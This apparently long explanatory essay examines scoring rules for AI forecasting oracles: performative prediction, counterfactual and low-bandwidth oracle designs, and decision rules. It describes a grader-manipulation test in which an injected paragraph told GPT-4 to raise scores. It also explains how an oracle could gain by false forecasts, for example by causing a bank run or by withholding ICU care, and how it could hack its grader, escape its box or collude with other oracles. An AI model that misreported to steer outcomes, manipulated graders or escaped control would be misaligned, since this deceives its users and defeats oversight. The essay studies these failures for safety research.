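| Direct GPT-4 and instructor's scores | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| ElicitationGPT and overall course grades | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Instructor's scores and overall course grades | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Direct GPT-4 and overall course grades | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

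ElicitationGPT's scores predicted course grades slightly better than the instructor's scores, but with so few students, differences of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. Its scores also depended heavily on the language model. With GPT-3.5, their correlation with the instructor's scores in the two algorithms classes fell from 0.65 to 0.18 and 0.11.

The direct method was easy to manipulate. Wu and Hartline added a paragraph to each student's review telling GPT-4 to give a slightly higher score. The average score rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt had warned the model about such tricks.

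Lu and colleagues tried to make the proper score agree better with the instructor's preferences. For each point, they let a computer choose the six scores that apply to the three possible reports and two possible truths. The computer minimised the squared difference between the total and the instructor's score, subject to the constraint that honesty stays optimal. On the two algorithms classes, the correlation with the instructor's scores for individual reviews was 0.717, against 0.294 for the averaged V-shaped rule without fitting. (These are ordinary correlations for single reviews, so they are not comparable with the rankings of students above.)

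I would not read much into 0.717. Each assignment had about 23 reviews, and the method fitted six scores for each of 10 to 12 points. Lu and colleagues describe no test on held-out reviews, so some of the improvement may come from fitting noise.

The fitted scores still depend on human judgement of relevance. Points about correctness had a large effect on the total and points about clarity had little, because the instructor had graded that way. The instructor's reviews also determine which points exist. The prompt that groups them instructs the model to ignore any opinion that fits no group, so a student who found a serious but unusual mistake might get no credit for it. ElicitationGPT's topic filter relies on a similar judgement, that topics with more summary points matter more.

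This is useful for an oracle, because an error-free list of atoms would match none of the points people care about and so would score no better than "I don't know". But the method gives this result only because people have already answered similar questions and shown what they wanted to know. People could use it to avoid grading every answer, but not to learn what a good answer to an entirely new kind of question would contain.

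Agreement with human graders is also not enough if an AI system will be trained to raise the score. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested scoring methods on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They checked whether deleting information lowered the scores, and whether adding empty sentences or exaggerating every claim raised them. Language models used as judges agreed best with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation.

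Methods based on mutual information, a measure of how much an answer reveals about an independent reference answer, were more robust. Rewriting an answer without new information about the reference cannot increase the true mutual information between them, although practical methods only estimate it. The best of these methods compared the two texts statement by statement and remained competitive with other methods in matching human ratings. However, mutual information, like Murphy's discrimination term, does not distinguish correct verdicts from consistently reversed ones. If an oracle reversed every verdict in all its answers, they would in theory contain just as much information about the references, because a reader who knew about the reversal could undo it.

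## Forecasts that change their own outcome

A newspaper that publishes a high probability of a run on a bank may frighten customers into withdrawing their money, which makes a run more likely. Other forecasts make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers down another road. Researchers call both kinds performative prediction, a term from a 2020 machine-learning paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Both violate an assumption used to prove that proper scoring rules reward honest reports, which is that the forecaster's belief *q* stays fixed while its report *p* varies.

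Let f(p) be the probability of the event after people see the report *p*. The forecaster knows this function, but the person scoring the forecaster usually does not. A report is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means the forecaster still believes it after making it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as the standard of honesty for performative predictions, because readers can rely on a probability that is still right after publication.

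### Two examples with the Brier score

Suppose an oracle publishes the probability p that a share price will rise this week, and some investors buy when the forecast is high. Let f(p) be the probability of a rise once p is published. In a market where few people follow the oracle, f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p. In a market where more people do, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point in both markets is 0.6.

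The expected Brier score is the same as before with f(p) in place of *q*:

−f(p)(1 − f(p)) − (p − f(p))²

The report can now change the first term, the penalty for uncertainty, as well as the second.

| Market | Report | True probability afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak influence, honest | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.2400 |
| Weak influence, best | 0.65 | 0.6125 | −0.2388 |
| Strong influence, honest | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.2400 |
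| Strong influence, best | 1 | 0.80 | −0.2000 |

In the first market, the expected score is −0.5p² + 0.65p − 0.45, which is highest at p = 0.65. The penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the gap between the forecast and the true probability, so a slight exaggeration adds very little to it. But exaggerating also makes the rise more likely and so easier to predict, which improves the score roughly in proportion to the exaggeration. In the second market, the squared terms cancel, leaving 0.1p − 0.3. This increases with p, so the oracle does best by forecasting a rise with certainty (p = 1), although the rise then has only an 80% chance of happening.

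More generally, suppose *f* is a straight line with slope *a* and fixed point *p\**. If *a* is below 1/2, the best Brier report is

p\* + a(p\* − 1/2)/(1 − 2a)

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. The oracle therefore exaggerates away from 50%. With a slope of 0.25 and a fixed point of 5/6, it already does best by reporting 1, although the true probability is then 0.875.

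The log score reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. The best report is about 0.646 in the first market and 0.82 in the second, where the true probability after the report is 0.71. An oracle scored this way never reports certainty unless the event is certain, because it would receive an infinite penalty for being wrong.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule rewards honesty for every possible *f*. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, some *f* has only that fixed point but gives another report a better score. Their proof starts from a world in which every forecast makes itself true. A report of *p* then earns G(p), and since *G* is strictly convex, some other report must earn more than the chosen fixed point. The proof then changes the world slightly, so that only the chosen point is still fixed.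 The scores change only slightly, so the other report is still better. Under the Brier score, for example, f(p) = 0.025 + 0.95p has its fixed point at 0.5, where the expected score is −0.25. A report of 1 makes the true probability 0.975 and has an expected score of −0.025.

Such cases are not rare. If the forecaster raises its report slightly, its expected score changes at the rate

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p)

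The first term pulls the report towards the truth, and the second is the effect of making the outcome easier or harder to predict. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the report can be optimal only if the second is zero too. This happens only if the forecast has no influence there, so f′(p) = 0, or if *G* is flat there, which for the Brier score is true only at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a smooth *f* drawn at random from a wide class, the probability that either condition holds at a fixed point is zero.

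The same expression gives a limit on the damage. At the best report, the two terms cancel (unless the report is 0 or 1), so

p − f(p) = f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p)

For the Brier score, this error equals f′(p)(p − 1/2), which is at most half the slope of *f*. If changing the oracle's report by 10 percentage points moves the event's probability by at most 1 point, the report will therefore be wrong by at most 5 points. For the log score, the limit is about 0.22 times the slope. When the slope is below 1, dividing either limit by 1 minus the slope limits how far the report can be from the fixed point.

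Builders can shrink the error by choosing a *G* for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. For the exponential G(p) = e^(Kp), this ratio is 1/K. With K = 25, the best report in the first market is 0.613, and the true probability afterwards is 0.603.

But the penalty for misreporting then varies enormously with the true probability. With K = 25, misreporting by one percentage point lowers the expected score about 270,000 times as much when the true probability is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a rule may be much worse at predicting some probabilities than others. They also prove that every rule with a similarly small error has this problem, and that the variation in the penalty grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

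Even this remedy fails when there are three or more possible outcomes. No proper scoring rule can then make the worst-case error arbitrarily small, and when the forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. An oracle that forecasts an election with three candidates would therefore need some other safeguard.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five outcomes under the Brier score to measure the typical size of the errors. They generated 1,000 random linear influence functions and found the best report for 948 of them within a time limit. The distance between the best report and the truth had a mean of 0.100 and a median of 0.076. Moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of 0.1. The best report was 0.152 from the fixed point on average. The position of the fixed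 point affected these errors more than the strength of the influence did. The random functions give the forecaster a good deal of influence, so the averages are weak evidence about the errors of an oracle whose forecasts few people read.

### Audits and flat pay

Chan proposes giving up strict propriety and relying on audits. He also uses a different standard of honesty, under which the forecaster should report the probability as it was before anyone published a forecast. In his "drift" model, publication moves this probability part of the way towards the report. The first market is an example, with an initial probability of 0.6 and a drift of one quarter.

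Chan adds an audit that catches larger misreports more often and imposes a fine. If the expected fine in the first market is half the squared misreport, the best report falls from 0.65 to 0.625. A fine nine times as large lowers it to 0.605. But no fine of this kind makes honesty exactly optimal under a strictly proper rule, unless the initial probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. For small exaggerations, the gain from a more predictable outcome grows in proportion to the exaggeration, while the fine grows only with its square.

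Chan's remedy is to pay the forecaster the same amount whatever happens. The report then affects only the expected fine, which is lowest for an honest report. This resembles paying a salary to an expert who faces an investigation if the figures look wrong. Chan concedes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. The auditor also has to detect how far the report is from the initial probability, and so must already know something about the answer.

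A forecast that is honest in Chan's sense can also mislead readers. In his "reversion" model, an extreme forecast makes the outcome less certain, for example because supporters stay at home when their candidate looks sure to win. Suppose a candidate starts with a 0.8 chance of winning. Publishing 0.8 lowers her chance to 0.69, so the report passes the audit but is inaccurate once published. The fixed point, where the forecast matches the chance it produces, is about 0.73. Without an audit, the forecaster gets its best expected Brier score by reporting about 0.68, which leaves her with a 0.76 chance, so here it understates its confidence.

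### Training towards fixed points

Builders can change how they train the oracle instead of hiding its answers from everybody. They can publish a forecast, see how often the event happens, and train the next forecast on those results as if it could not affect them. Under a strictly proper rule, the oracle does best against a fixed frequency by reporting that frequency, so each new forecast is f of the last one. In the first market, an initial forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.675, 0.619 and then 0.605. Each round of retraining removes three-quarters of the remaining distance to 0.6.

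Builders can get the same result in gradient training, which adjusts a model in small steps that improve its score. At a report of 0.65 in the first market, accuracy contributes −0.075 to the gradient and the reward for a more predictable outcome contributes +0.075. These cancel, so training on the full score would leave the report at 0.65. If the training program treats the outcome probability as a constant, which is called stopping the gradient, only the accuracy term remains and the report falls to 0.6.

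Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast performatively stable if it is the best response to the outcomes it produces, and performatively optimal if no other forecast scores better once its influence on the outcome is counted. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Online learning methods that minimise regret, the score lost by not giving the best response to each round's probabilities, also bring prediction errors towards zero on average. Repeated retraining, however, converges only under certain conditions. It is enough that the outcome's probability, as a function of the forecast, has a slope between −1 and 1. If raising the forecast sharply lowers that probability, each round of retraining can overshoot.

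### A fixed point can still be a disaster

An *f* with several fixed points permits several honest forecasts, and some may be much worse for the public than others. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a bank run in which

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all make themselves true. The table also shows the best report at each end of the scale.

| Reported probability of a run | True probability afterwards | Expected Brier score |
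|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The two honest forecasts, 10% and 90%, get the same expected score, although the 90% forecast probably ruins the bank. If the oracle is free to report any probability, it scores best by reporting that a run is certain, because in this example a run is slightly easier to predict than the absence of one. The Brier score does not penalize the oracle for causing a run.

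An exponential rule would bring the oracle's forecast close to a fixed point, but because *G* is convex, the oracle would still favour either the highest or the lowest one. With G(p) = e^(Kp), it would favour the highest. Builders who knew that a low probability was the safe outcome could use e^(−Kp) instead, but they would then be putting their own preferences about banks into what was meant to be a measure of accuracy.

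Retraining stops the oracle from choosing among fixed points to improve its score. The fixed point it reaches depends on the first forecast, with anything below 60% leading to 10% and anything above 60% leading to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could be safer than an oracle that looks for the best-scoring fixed point, because nothing optimises which one is reached. Whether the first forecast was 55% or 65% would still make a great difference to a bank's customers.

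### Forecasting each possible reaction

Some forecasts have no fixed point. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example that could describe a Covid forecast. The authorities intervene if the forecast probability of many infections is above 0.5, and intervening lowers the true probability from 0.8 to 0.25. No forecast therefore matches the probability that results from it, and repeated retraining would make the forecast alternate between 0.8 and 0.25 forever. The report with the best expected Brier score is 0.5, but the authorities then do nothing and the true probability is 0.8.

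If the reaction is reversed, so that a forecast of 0.5 or more leads to the 0.8 probability, both 0.25 and 0.8 are correct forecasts. The expected Brier score is −0.16 for 0.8 and −0.1875 for 0.25, so the forecaster scores higher by making infections likely. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) also uses this version.

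One proposal is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible reaction to the forecast. The Covid forecaster would report 0.25 with an intervention and 0.8 without one. Both numbers stay correct whatever the authorities do, because the forecast can affect infections only through their decision. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already does this when it publishes temperature forecasts for different emission scenarios.

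The conditions have to separate the forecast from the outcome, meaning they block every path by which one could affect the other. If an alarming forecast also persuades people to stay at home before the authorities decide, conditioning on the intervention alone does not separate them, and the forecaster must also condition on people's movements. Boeken and colleagues prove that if all anyone knows is which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the conditions separate forecast and outcome. They acknowledge that assuming this separation may be hard to justify in practice. Conditional forecasts are also less informative because they do not give the overall probability of an outbreak. Estimating it would require predicting the authorities' decision, and that prediction could again be performative.

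Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may have no incentive to report it. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who exaggerates the traffic on Route A so that drivers take Route B, where jams are easier to predict. Suppose the chance of a jam is 50% if drivers take Route A and 80% if they take Route B, and they choose the route with the lower forecast. If the forecaster is honest, drivers take Route A and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster claims that Route A has a 90% chance of a jam, drivers take Route B, so the false claim is never tested and the honest forecast of 80% for Route B gets a better expected score of −0.16.

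Sometimes the forecast that people do test is also false. In another of Boeken's examples, the correct forecasts for two conditions are 0.5 and 0.25. Reporting them brings about the first condition and scores −0.25. Reporting 0.4 for both brings about the second condition and scores −0.21, even though the correct forecast for that condition is 0.25.

Boeken and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem that generalises this example. It covers any ordinary scoring rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy outcome can score better than a correct forecast of a hard one. The Brier and log scores are both such rules. If the forecast can influence the conditions in any way, such a rule will sometimes reward a false forecast for a condition that occurs, even when the forecast can affect the outcome only through the conditions.

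Boeken and colleagues offer two ways around the theorem. The first applies when somebody uses the forecasts to choose an action. The forecaster's score is the decision-maker's payoff plus a small strictly proper score for the forecast that people can test. The maximum of this extra score must be smaller than the difference in expected payoff between any two actions, so that the forecaster never gains by steering the decision. In the traffic example, suppose drivers get 1 for a clear road and 0 for a jam. Their expected payoffs are 0.5 on Route A and 0.2 on Route B, so the extra score could be a quarter of (1 + the Brier score). The forecaster's expected score is then 0.69 if it is honest and 0.41 if it makes the false claim about Route A. For the same setting, Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, instead proposes competition between forecasters.

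The second way removes the reward for easy outcomes. The builders score only the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, which is zero for every correct forecast. This also works for the first market, where 0.6 now beats 0.65. The builders do not know the true probability, so they estimate the gap from *n* cases with the same forecast under the same condition. If the event happened in a fraction *m* of the cases, the estimate is

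(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in *m*. If 100 similar towns receive a forecast of 0.4 and 31 have an outbreak, the estimated penalty is 0.0081 − 0.0022 = 0.0059. The estimate is correct on average with as few as two cases, but it is undefined with one, so the method cannot score a forecast of a single election. The cases must also be repetitions of the same situation. If the builders pool different towns merely because they received the same forecast, the formula measures only miscalibration, and an oracle can get a perfect score by giving every town the base rate.

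Boeken and colleagues also show that conditional forecasts make retraining simpler. If the conditions separate the forecast from the outcome and each condition sometimes occurs, one round of retraining with enough data gives the correct forecast, and later rounds leave it unchanged. For Covid, the second requirement means that the authorities must sometimes intervene and sometimes not, whatever the forecast.

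Correct forecasts can still lead to harm. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, so doctors withhold treatment from them. The patients do badly, the model gets a good score, and nobody learns whether treatment would have helped.

### One false answer in exchange for ten good ones

A forecast can also change events other than the one it is about. *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2013), in which Emily walks through the Garden of Epistemic Imps. A child is playing in front of her, and more children, who can read her mind, are waiting in a summerhouse. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, they will all come out to play, but if she is certain that there is one, they will come out with probability 1/2.

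With ten children in the summerhouse, Emily has eleven beliefs to score. If she believes that the child in front of her is there, she scores a perfect 0 for that belief, but her best credence for each of the other ten is 0.5, which scores −0.25. Her expected total Brier score is 10 × (−0.25) = −2.5. If she convinces herself that the child is not there, she scores −1 for that belief but can predict the other ten perfectly, for a total of −1. The two totals would be equal with four children in the summerhouse, and with more than four the false belief would score higher.

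The log score gives an infinite penalty for denying something certain, but a false belief can still score better than the truth. Suppose the other children's probability of coming out falls linearly from 1 to 1/2 as Emily's belief in the first child rises from 0 to 1. Her best belief in the first child is then about 5.5%, with an expected total score of −4.16, compared with −6.93 for believing the truth.

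Greaves raised the case as a problem for theories that judge beliefs by their expected accuracy, and philosophers disagree about whether those theories recommend the false belief. The question is simpler for an oracle, because its reports are outputs and its builders decide how to combine the scores. If the scores are summed, the oracle can improve its total by falsely reporting that one bank has closed, provided that the panic makes the fate of ten others easy enough to predict. It might answer the ten questions about those banks honestly. Averaging the scores would leave the same incentive, since it divides both totals by eleven.

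A larger weight on the first question would stop the lie from improving Emily's total score. Under the Brier score, the weight has to exceed 2.5, and it has to be larger if there are more children. Retraining with the outcomes held fixed also works, and it doesn't require calculating a weight. The child is there whatever Emily believes, so her best response to that question is always 1, and changing it cannot improve her other ten scores.

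## The counterfactual oracle: scoring answers nobody has read

A forecast of a bank run cannot help cause one if no customer sees it. If builders scored only unread forecasts, the outcome would no longer depend on the report, and a strictly proper rule would reward honesty again. But an unread forecast is useless to the people who asked for it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose hiding a few answers at random and scoring the oracle only on those, while people read and use the rest. The oracle is called "counterfactual" because it then answers every question as if nobody were going to read the answer.

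Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle for the worst case. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, which would give it the highest possible reward.

### How the design works

Each run of the oracle, called an episode, has five steps:

1. The users ask about something that a computer can check later from a source they name in advance, such as a company's share price in three months.
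2. The oracle produces its answer.
3. With a small probability ε, a random event hides the answer from everybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. After an erasure, an automated system stores the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.
5. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

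Let *r* be the probability of the event if nobody reads the answer. An oracle that reports *p* expects a reward of

ε[r S(p, 1) + (1 − r) S(p, 0)] + (1 − ε) × 0

The bracketed term is the ordinary expected score of a forecaster with belief *r*. Nobody reads the answer in that case, so *r* does not depend on *p*. Multiplying by ε does not change which report is best, and the second term is the same for every report. The oracle therefore does best by reporting *p* = *r*.

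In the earlier bank example, an oracle scored on visible forecasts did best by announcing that a run was certain. Suppose a run has a 10% chance if nobody reads the forecast. When an erasure hides the forecast, announcing that a run is certain has an expected Brier score of −0.90, while an honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of −0.09.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An oracle can increase its reward by influencing the world only if its answer affects the world and that effect changes its reward. The design never meets both conditions at once, because the reward is fixed whenever people read the answer, and an answer nobody reads has no effect on the world.

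Any other fixed reward would give the oracle the same reason to be honest. But no Brier score is above 0, so an oracle that could influence the random draw would prefer to have people read its answer. The oracle must also be unable to predict the draw. If it knew people would read its answer, it could say anything, because every answer would earn the same reward. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the equivalent rule for training, which is that the builders should choose the training cases after the system has answered, so that it cannot treat those cases differently.

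The oracle can answer several questions in one episode, with the scores added up. It can also choose what to forecast, but then the builders need to choose the scoring rule carefully. Suppose they ask it to name the most likely winner of an election and give that candidate's probability. If it believes the three candidates have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it maximises its expected Brier score by naming the least likely one, which gives −0.16 against −0.25 for the favourite. Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this with a rule whose expected-score function *G* rises with the probability. Adding 1 to the Brier score whenever the named candidate wins gives such a rule, with expected scores of 0.25 for the favourite and 0.04 for the least likely candidate.

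### What a 1% chance of hiding costs

If builders hide 1% of the answers, they need 10,000 questions on average to get 100 scored answers. At 20 questions a day, that takes about 500 days, plus the time until the last outcomes are known. Hiding 10% would cut the average to 1,000 questions, but users would lose one answer in ten.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call this slowness and expense the main drawback of the training method. The method also gives up chances to learn from the visible answers. A commenter in the thread *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* adds that a learning program might treat the zeros for visible answers as feedback on their quality. With 99 such zeros for each real score, it might never learn the right thing. Another participant suggests skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer. The builders could also train the oracle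 on past data first and use the hidden answers only to keep it up to date.

Hiding answers also weakens the incentive to do research. If the builders score 1% of the answers, the 80% signal, which was worth 0.09 to a forecaster with a belief of 0.5, is worth 0.0009. The oracle would not pay even 0.001 for it. The expert who pays for coin flips would buy about a tenth as many, since the number grows with the square root of the score, and the typical error would be about three times as large. The forecasts would still be honest but less well informed.

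Multiplying the scores of hidden answers by 100 restores the original incentive. If the only deterrent to research is a penalty that the builders impose for computing, they could instead impose it only after an erasure, so that the expected penalty and expected reward shrink by the same factor.

### Forecasts for a world without the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the prediction, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When people could read the prediction, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on those people could read.

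In one example, a company would make 6 if nobody read the forecast. The trained network predicts 6, but investors and customers react to the forecast, and the company makes 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is designed to predict what happens if nobody reads its forecast, not this fixed point. The network was trained only on cases where the forecast was hidden, so the experiment illustrates the difference between the two targets but does not test whether a capable system would refrain from manipulating people.

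People sometimes want a forecast that stops being true once they read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about warnings of future risks. The Covid example had no fixed point, but a counterfactual oracle still gives a definite answer of 0.8, the chance of many infections if the authorities do nothing. This warning then leads them to intervene. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning. Users would lose no real answers, but the forecasts would be only as accurate as that imagined world.

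Rubi and Johannes suggest bringing the two worlds closer together by showing people a much simpler forecaster's answer whenever an erasure hides the oracle's. If the simple forecast were 6, the oracle would learn to predict 7.8. Publishing 7.8 would lead to a profit of 8.88, so the error would be 1.08 instead of 1.8.

The meaning of the oracle's answer also depends on what people do after an erasure. For example, the oracle can usefully forecast whether a medical treatment will work only if people would test the treatment even without seeing the forecast.

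### A grader the oracle cannot fool

No person can check a hidden answer, so its score depends entirely on the automated system. If that system sometimes records the wrong result, the oracle will factor those errors into every answer, including the ones people read.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cannot manipulate this system. The post on online supervised learning at first defended the assumption, arguing that a program that only measures the distance between two stored numbers is too simple to hack. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that the grader is still a physical machine that the oracle might affect. The post's author later partly agreed, because an oracle that escaped its box could change the recorded outcome without touching the grading program.

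SilentCal (2018) points out in *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* that the design removes the reward for a manipulative answer but does not restrict how the oracle works the answer out. An oracle that took over other people's computers to make a better forecast would expect a higher score for its hidden answers, just as it would under ordinary scoring.

### Caring only about the current episode

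An oracle whose objective also includes later scores has an incentive to mislead its readers. Suppose it assigns 0.7 to today's question, but reporting 0.9 would lead people to ask an easier question tomorrow, one to which it would assign 0.95 instead of 0.5. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased and scored, the false report worsens today's expected Brier score by 0.01 × 0.04, or 0.0004. People have a 99% chance of reading the report, so the easier question improves tomorrow's expected score by 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.2025, or about 0.0020, which is five times as much.

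Shutting the oracle down after each answer is meant to prevent this, but it does not determine the oracle's goals. The same online discussion gives an example of how training could go wrong, in which a program leaves a model unchanged after each success and scrambles it after each failure. After enough episodes, the surviving model is likely to be one that makes its own future tasks easier, even though the program evaluated each episode separately. Ordinary gradient training has no obvious mechanism of this kind. Rubi and Johannes think many training methods could plausibly produce an oracle whose goals concern only its current question, but they know of no way to make this more likely.

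### When people can read another oracle's answer

If an erasure hides an answer and the users ask a second oracle the same question, they will probably read the new answer. The first oracle's score then depends on a world that a forecast has influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again. Rubi and Johannes expect users to want every answer and to ask again anyway, perhaps in different words.

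In the company example, an oracle that expects people to read a forecast of 6 from its twin should predict 7.8. If the twin reasons the same way and publishes 7.8, the best prediction becomes 8.88, and so on towards the fixed point of 10.5. Two firms can cause this convergence even if neither asks a question twice. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each consulting a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. When one firm's answer is hidden, people can usually still read the other's, so the forecasts settle at a fixed point. In the bank example, that point could be the 90% forecast.

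In *Oracle paper*, a forum discussion of the design, a reader asked why the oracle should not also assume that all its future answers would be hidden. Armstrong replied that its answers would then describe a very improbable world with a very frustrated user. If each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden, three in a row will be hidden only once in a million attempts. He preferred to limit repeated questions.

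Armstrong later offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, and a participant in the discussion of his *Contest* suggested "erasure insurance". After an erasure, the owners would stop using oracles until the date of the hidden forecast had passed, and the insurance would compensate their clients. This would work for one owner's oracles, but rival firms would have to agree on a shared random draw that hid all their answers at once.

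### Choosing from a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but allows the oracle to choose only from a short list of answers that its builders consider safe. In the extreme case it can say only "yes" or "no", and neither word is likely to persuade anyone to release it. People act on the answer, see what happens and reward the oracle. If it has to name the stock that will do best, its reward could fall in equal steps from 1 for the best performer to 0 for the worst.

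People read the answer, so it can still change the outcome. Suppose that without any advice, stock A has a 60% chance of doing best and stock B has 40%. If naming A raises its chance to 70% and naming B raises its chance to 80%, an oracle rewarded for naming the winner will name B. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same as if the oracle had said nothing.

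The list also has to stay short. If the builders trust messages of up to 5 bits but need to choose among 1,024 answers, they might ask two oracles for 5 bits each, but the two halves could combine into a dangerous message. Splitting the answer is safe only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break Oracles*, Armstrong concedes that cooperation between oracles can defeat the counterfactual design as well, because each oracle could use its visible answers to arrange a high reward for the other.

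The low-bandwidth oracle suits searches in which people can check the chosen answer. In one contest entry, the oracle picks a location in a computer program and a type of bug. Experts then check that location and reward the oracle according to how serious the bug is. Naming a location does not create a bug there, so the oracle cannot make its answer true by giving it.

The counterfactual oracle suits questions that need long or precise answers and that a computer can grade, even if reading the forecast would change the outcome. One entry in the $1,000 Oracle contest gives it every Metaculus question due to resolve by a certain date. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for this design asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. For example, the oracle could predict the best posts on an AI safety forum, and after an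 erasure a program would compare its prediction with the posts people actually wrote. Another entry asks for future newspaper articles as a warning of disasters. These articles could be falsely reassuring, because the oracle would never be scored for predicting a disaster that destroyed its grader.

Both designs can help choose which of 100 research projects to fund, but the low-bandwidth oracle gets feedback far more often. Its users fund the project it names and another picked at random, then reward it according to how much better its choice did. The users of a counterfactual oracle commit to funding two random projects after each erasure. With a 1% chance of erasure, that oracle would get feedback on the project it named in only one episode in 5,000. Asking it for a forecast for every project would provide more feedback, since each erasure would then test two forecasts.

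## Choosing between actions on an oracle's forecasts

A funder who asks an oracle about 100 research projects learns how a project turns out only after paying for it. If the funder backs one project, the other 99 forecasts never get a score, so the oracle can give false forecasts for those projects without lowering its accuracy score.

Suppose a funder is choosing between two projects. The oracle knows that project 1 would succeed with probability 0.5 and project 2 with probability 0.2. The funder asks for a conditional forecast for each project, which is the probability that it succeeds if the funder funds it. A decision rule turns such forecasts into a choice. The funder uses the "max" rule, which picks the option with the best forecast.

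If the oracle reports its true probabilities, the funder pays for project 1 and the oracle's expected log score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. If it instead reports a chance of only 0.1 for project 1 and its true probability for project 2, the funder pays for project 2 and the expected score rises to 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8, or −0.500. The only false forecast is about project 1, which nobody will carry out. The Brier score has the same fault, as in the earlier traffic example.

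Hudson discusses a similar example and another where lives are at stake. Some patients in an intensive care unit have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would lower to 20%. If the oracle claims that extra care would make death even more likely, the unit withholds it, and the oracle's expected log score is −0.325 for correctly forecasting a 90% chance of death. Honest forecasts would save most of these patients but give the oracle a lower expected score of −0.500.

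### Why no symmetric score works

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single forecaster when the decision-maker uses the max rule. Under a symmetric rule, swapping the labels "success" and "failure" does not change any score. The log and Brier scores are symmetric.

The expected-score function *G* shows why the proof works for two outcomes. If the funded project succeeds with probability *q*, an honest forecast has an expected score of *G*(*q*). Under a symmetric rule, *G*(*q*) equals *G*(1 − *q*), and since *G* is strictly convex, its lowest point is at 0.5. A project with an even chance of success therefore gives the oracle its lowest expected score, so the oracle would prefer the funder to back a project that is certain to fail.

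The builders can avoid this with an asymmetric rule that adds 1 to the Brier score whenever the funded project succeeds. The oracle's expected score is then higher if the funder backs project 1, so it has no incentive to lie. The same adjustment gets the counterfactual oracle to name the most likely winner of an election.

But the builders have now told the oracle that success is good. This is easy for one project with two outcomes. For a decision that affects health, prices and politics at once, they would have to specify how good every possible result is, and scoring the oracle on accuracy was meant to avoid this.

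### Sometimes taking the worse action

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues keep the score neutral and change the decision rule. Their decision-maker picks an action at random, giving every available action a nonzero probability, and divides the score by the probability of the action it picked.

Suppose the funder backs the project with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other project 10% of the time. The oracle's score is multiplied by 1/0.9 if the funder backs the favourite and by 10 if it backs the other project. These factors cancel the probabilities, so an honest oracle expects −0.693 − 0.500 ≈ −1.194 whichever project is the favourite. Claiming 0.1 for project 1 still makes project 2 the favourite, but the expected score falls to −1.704 because the funder might back project 1 anyway and test the false forecast.

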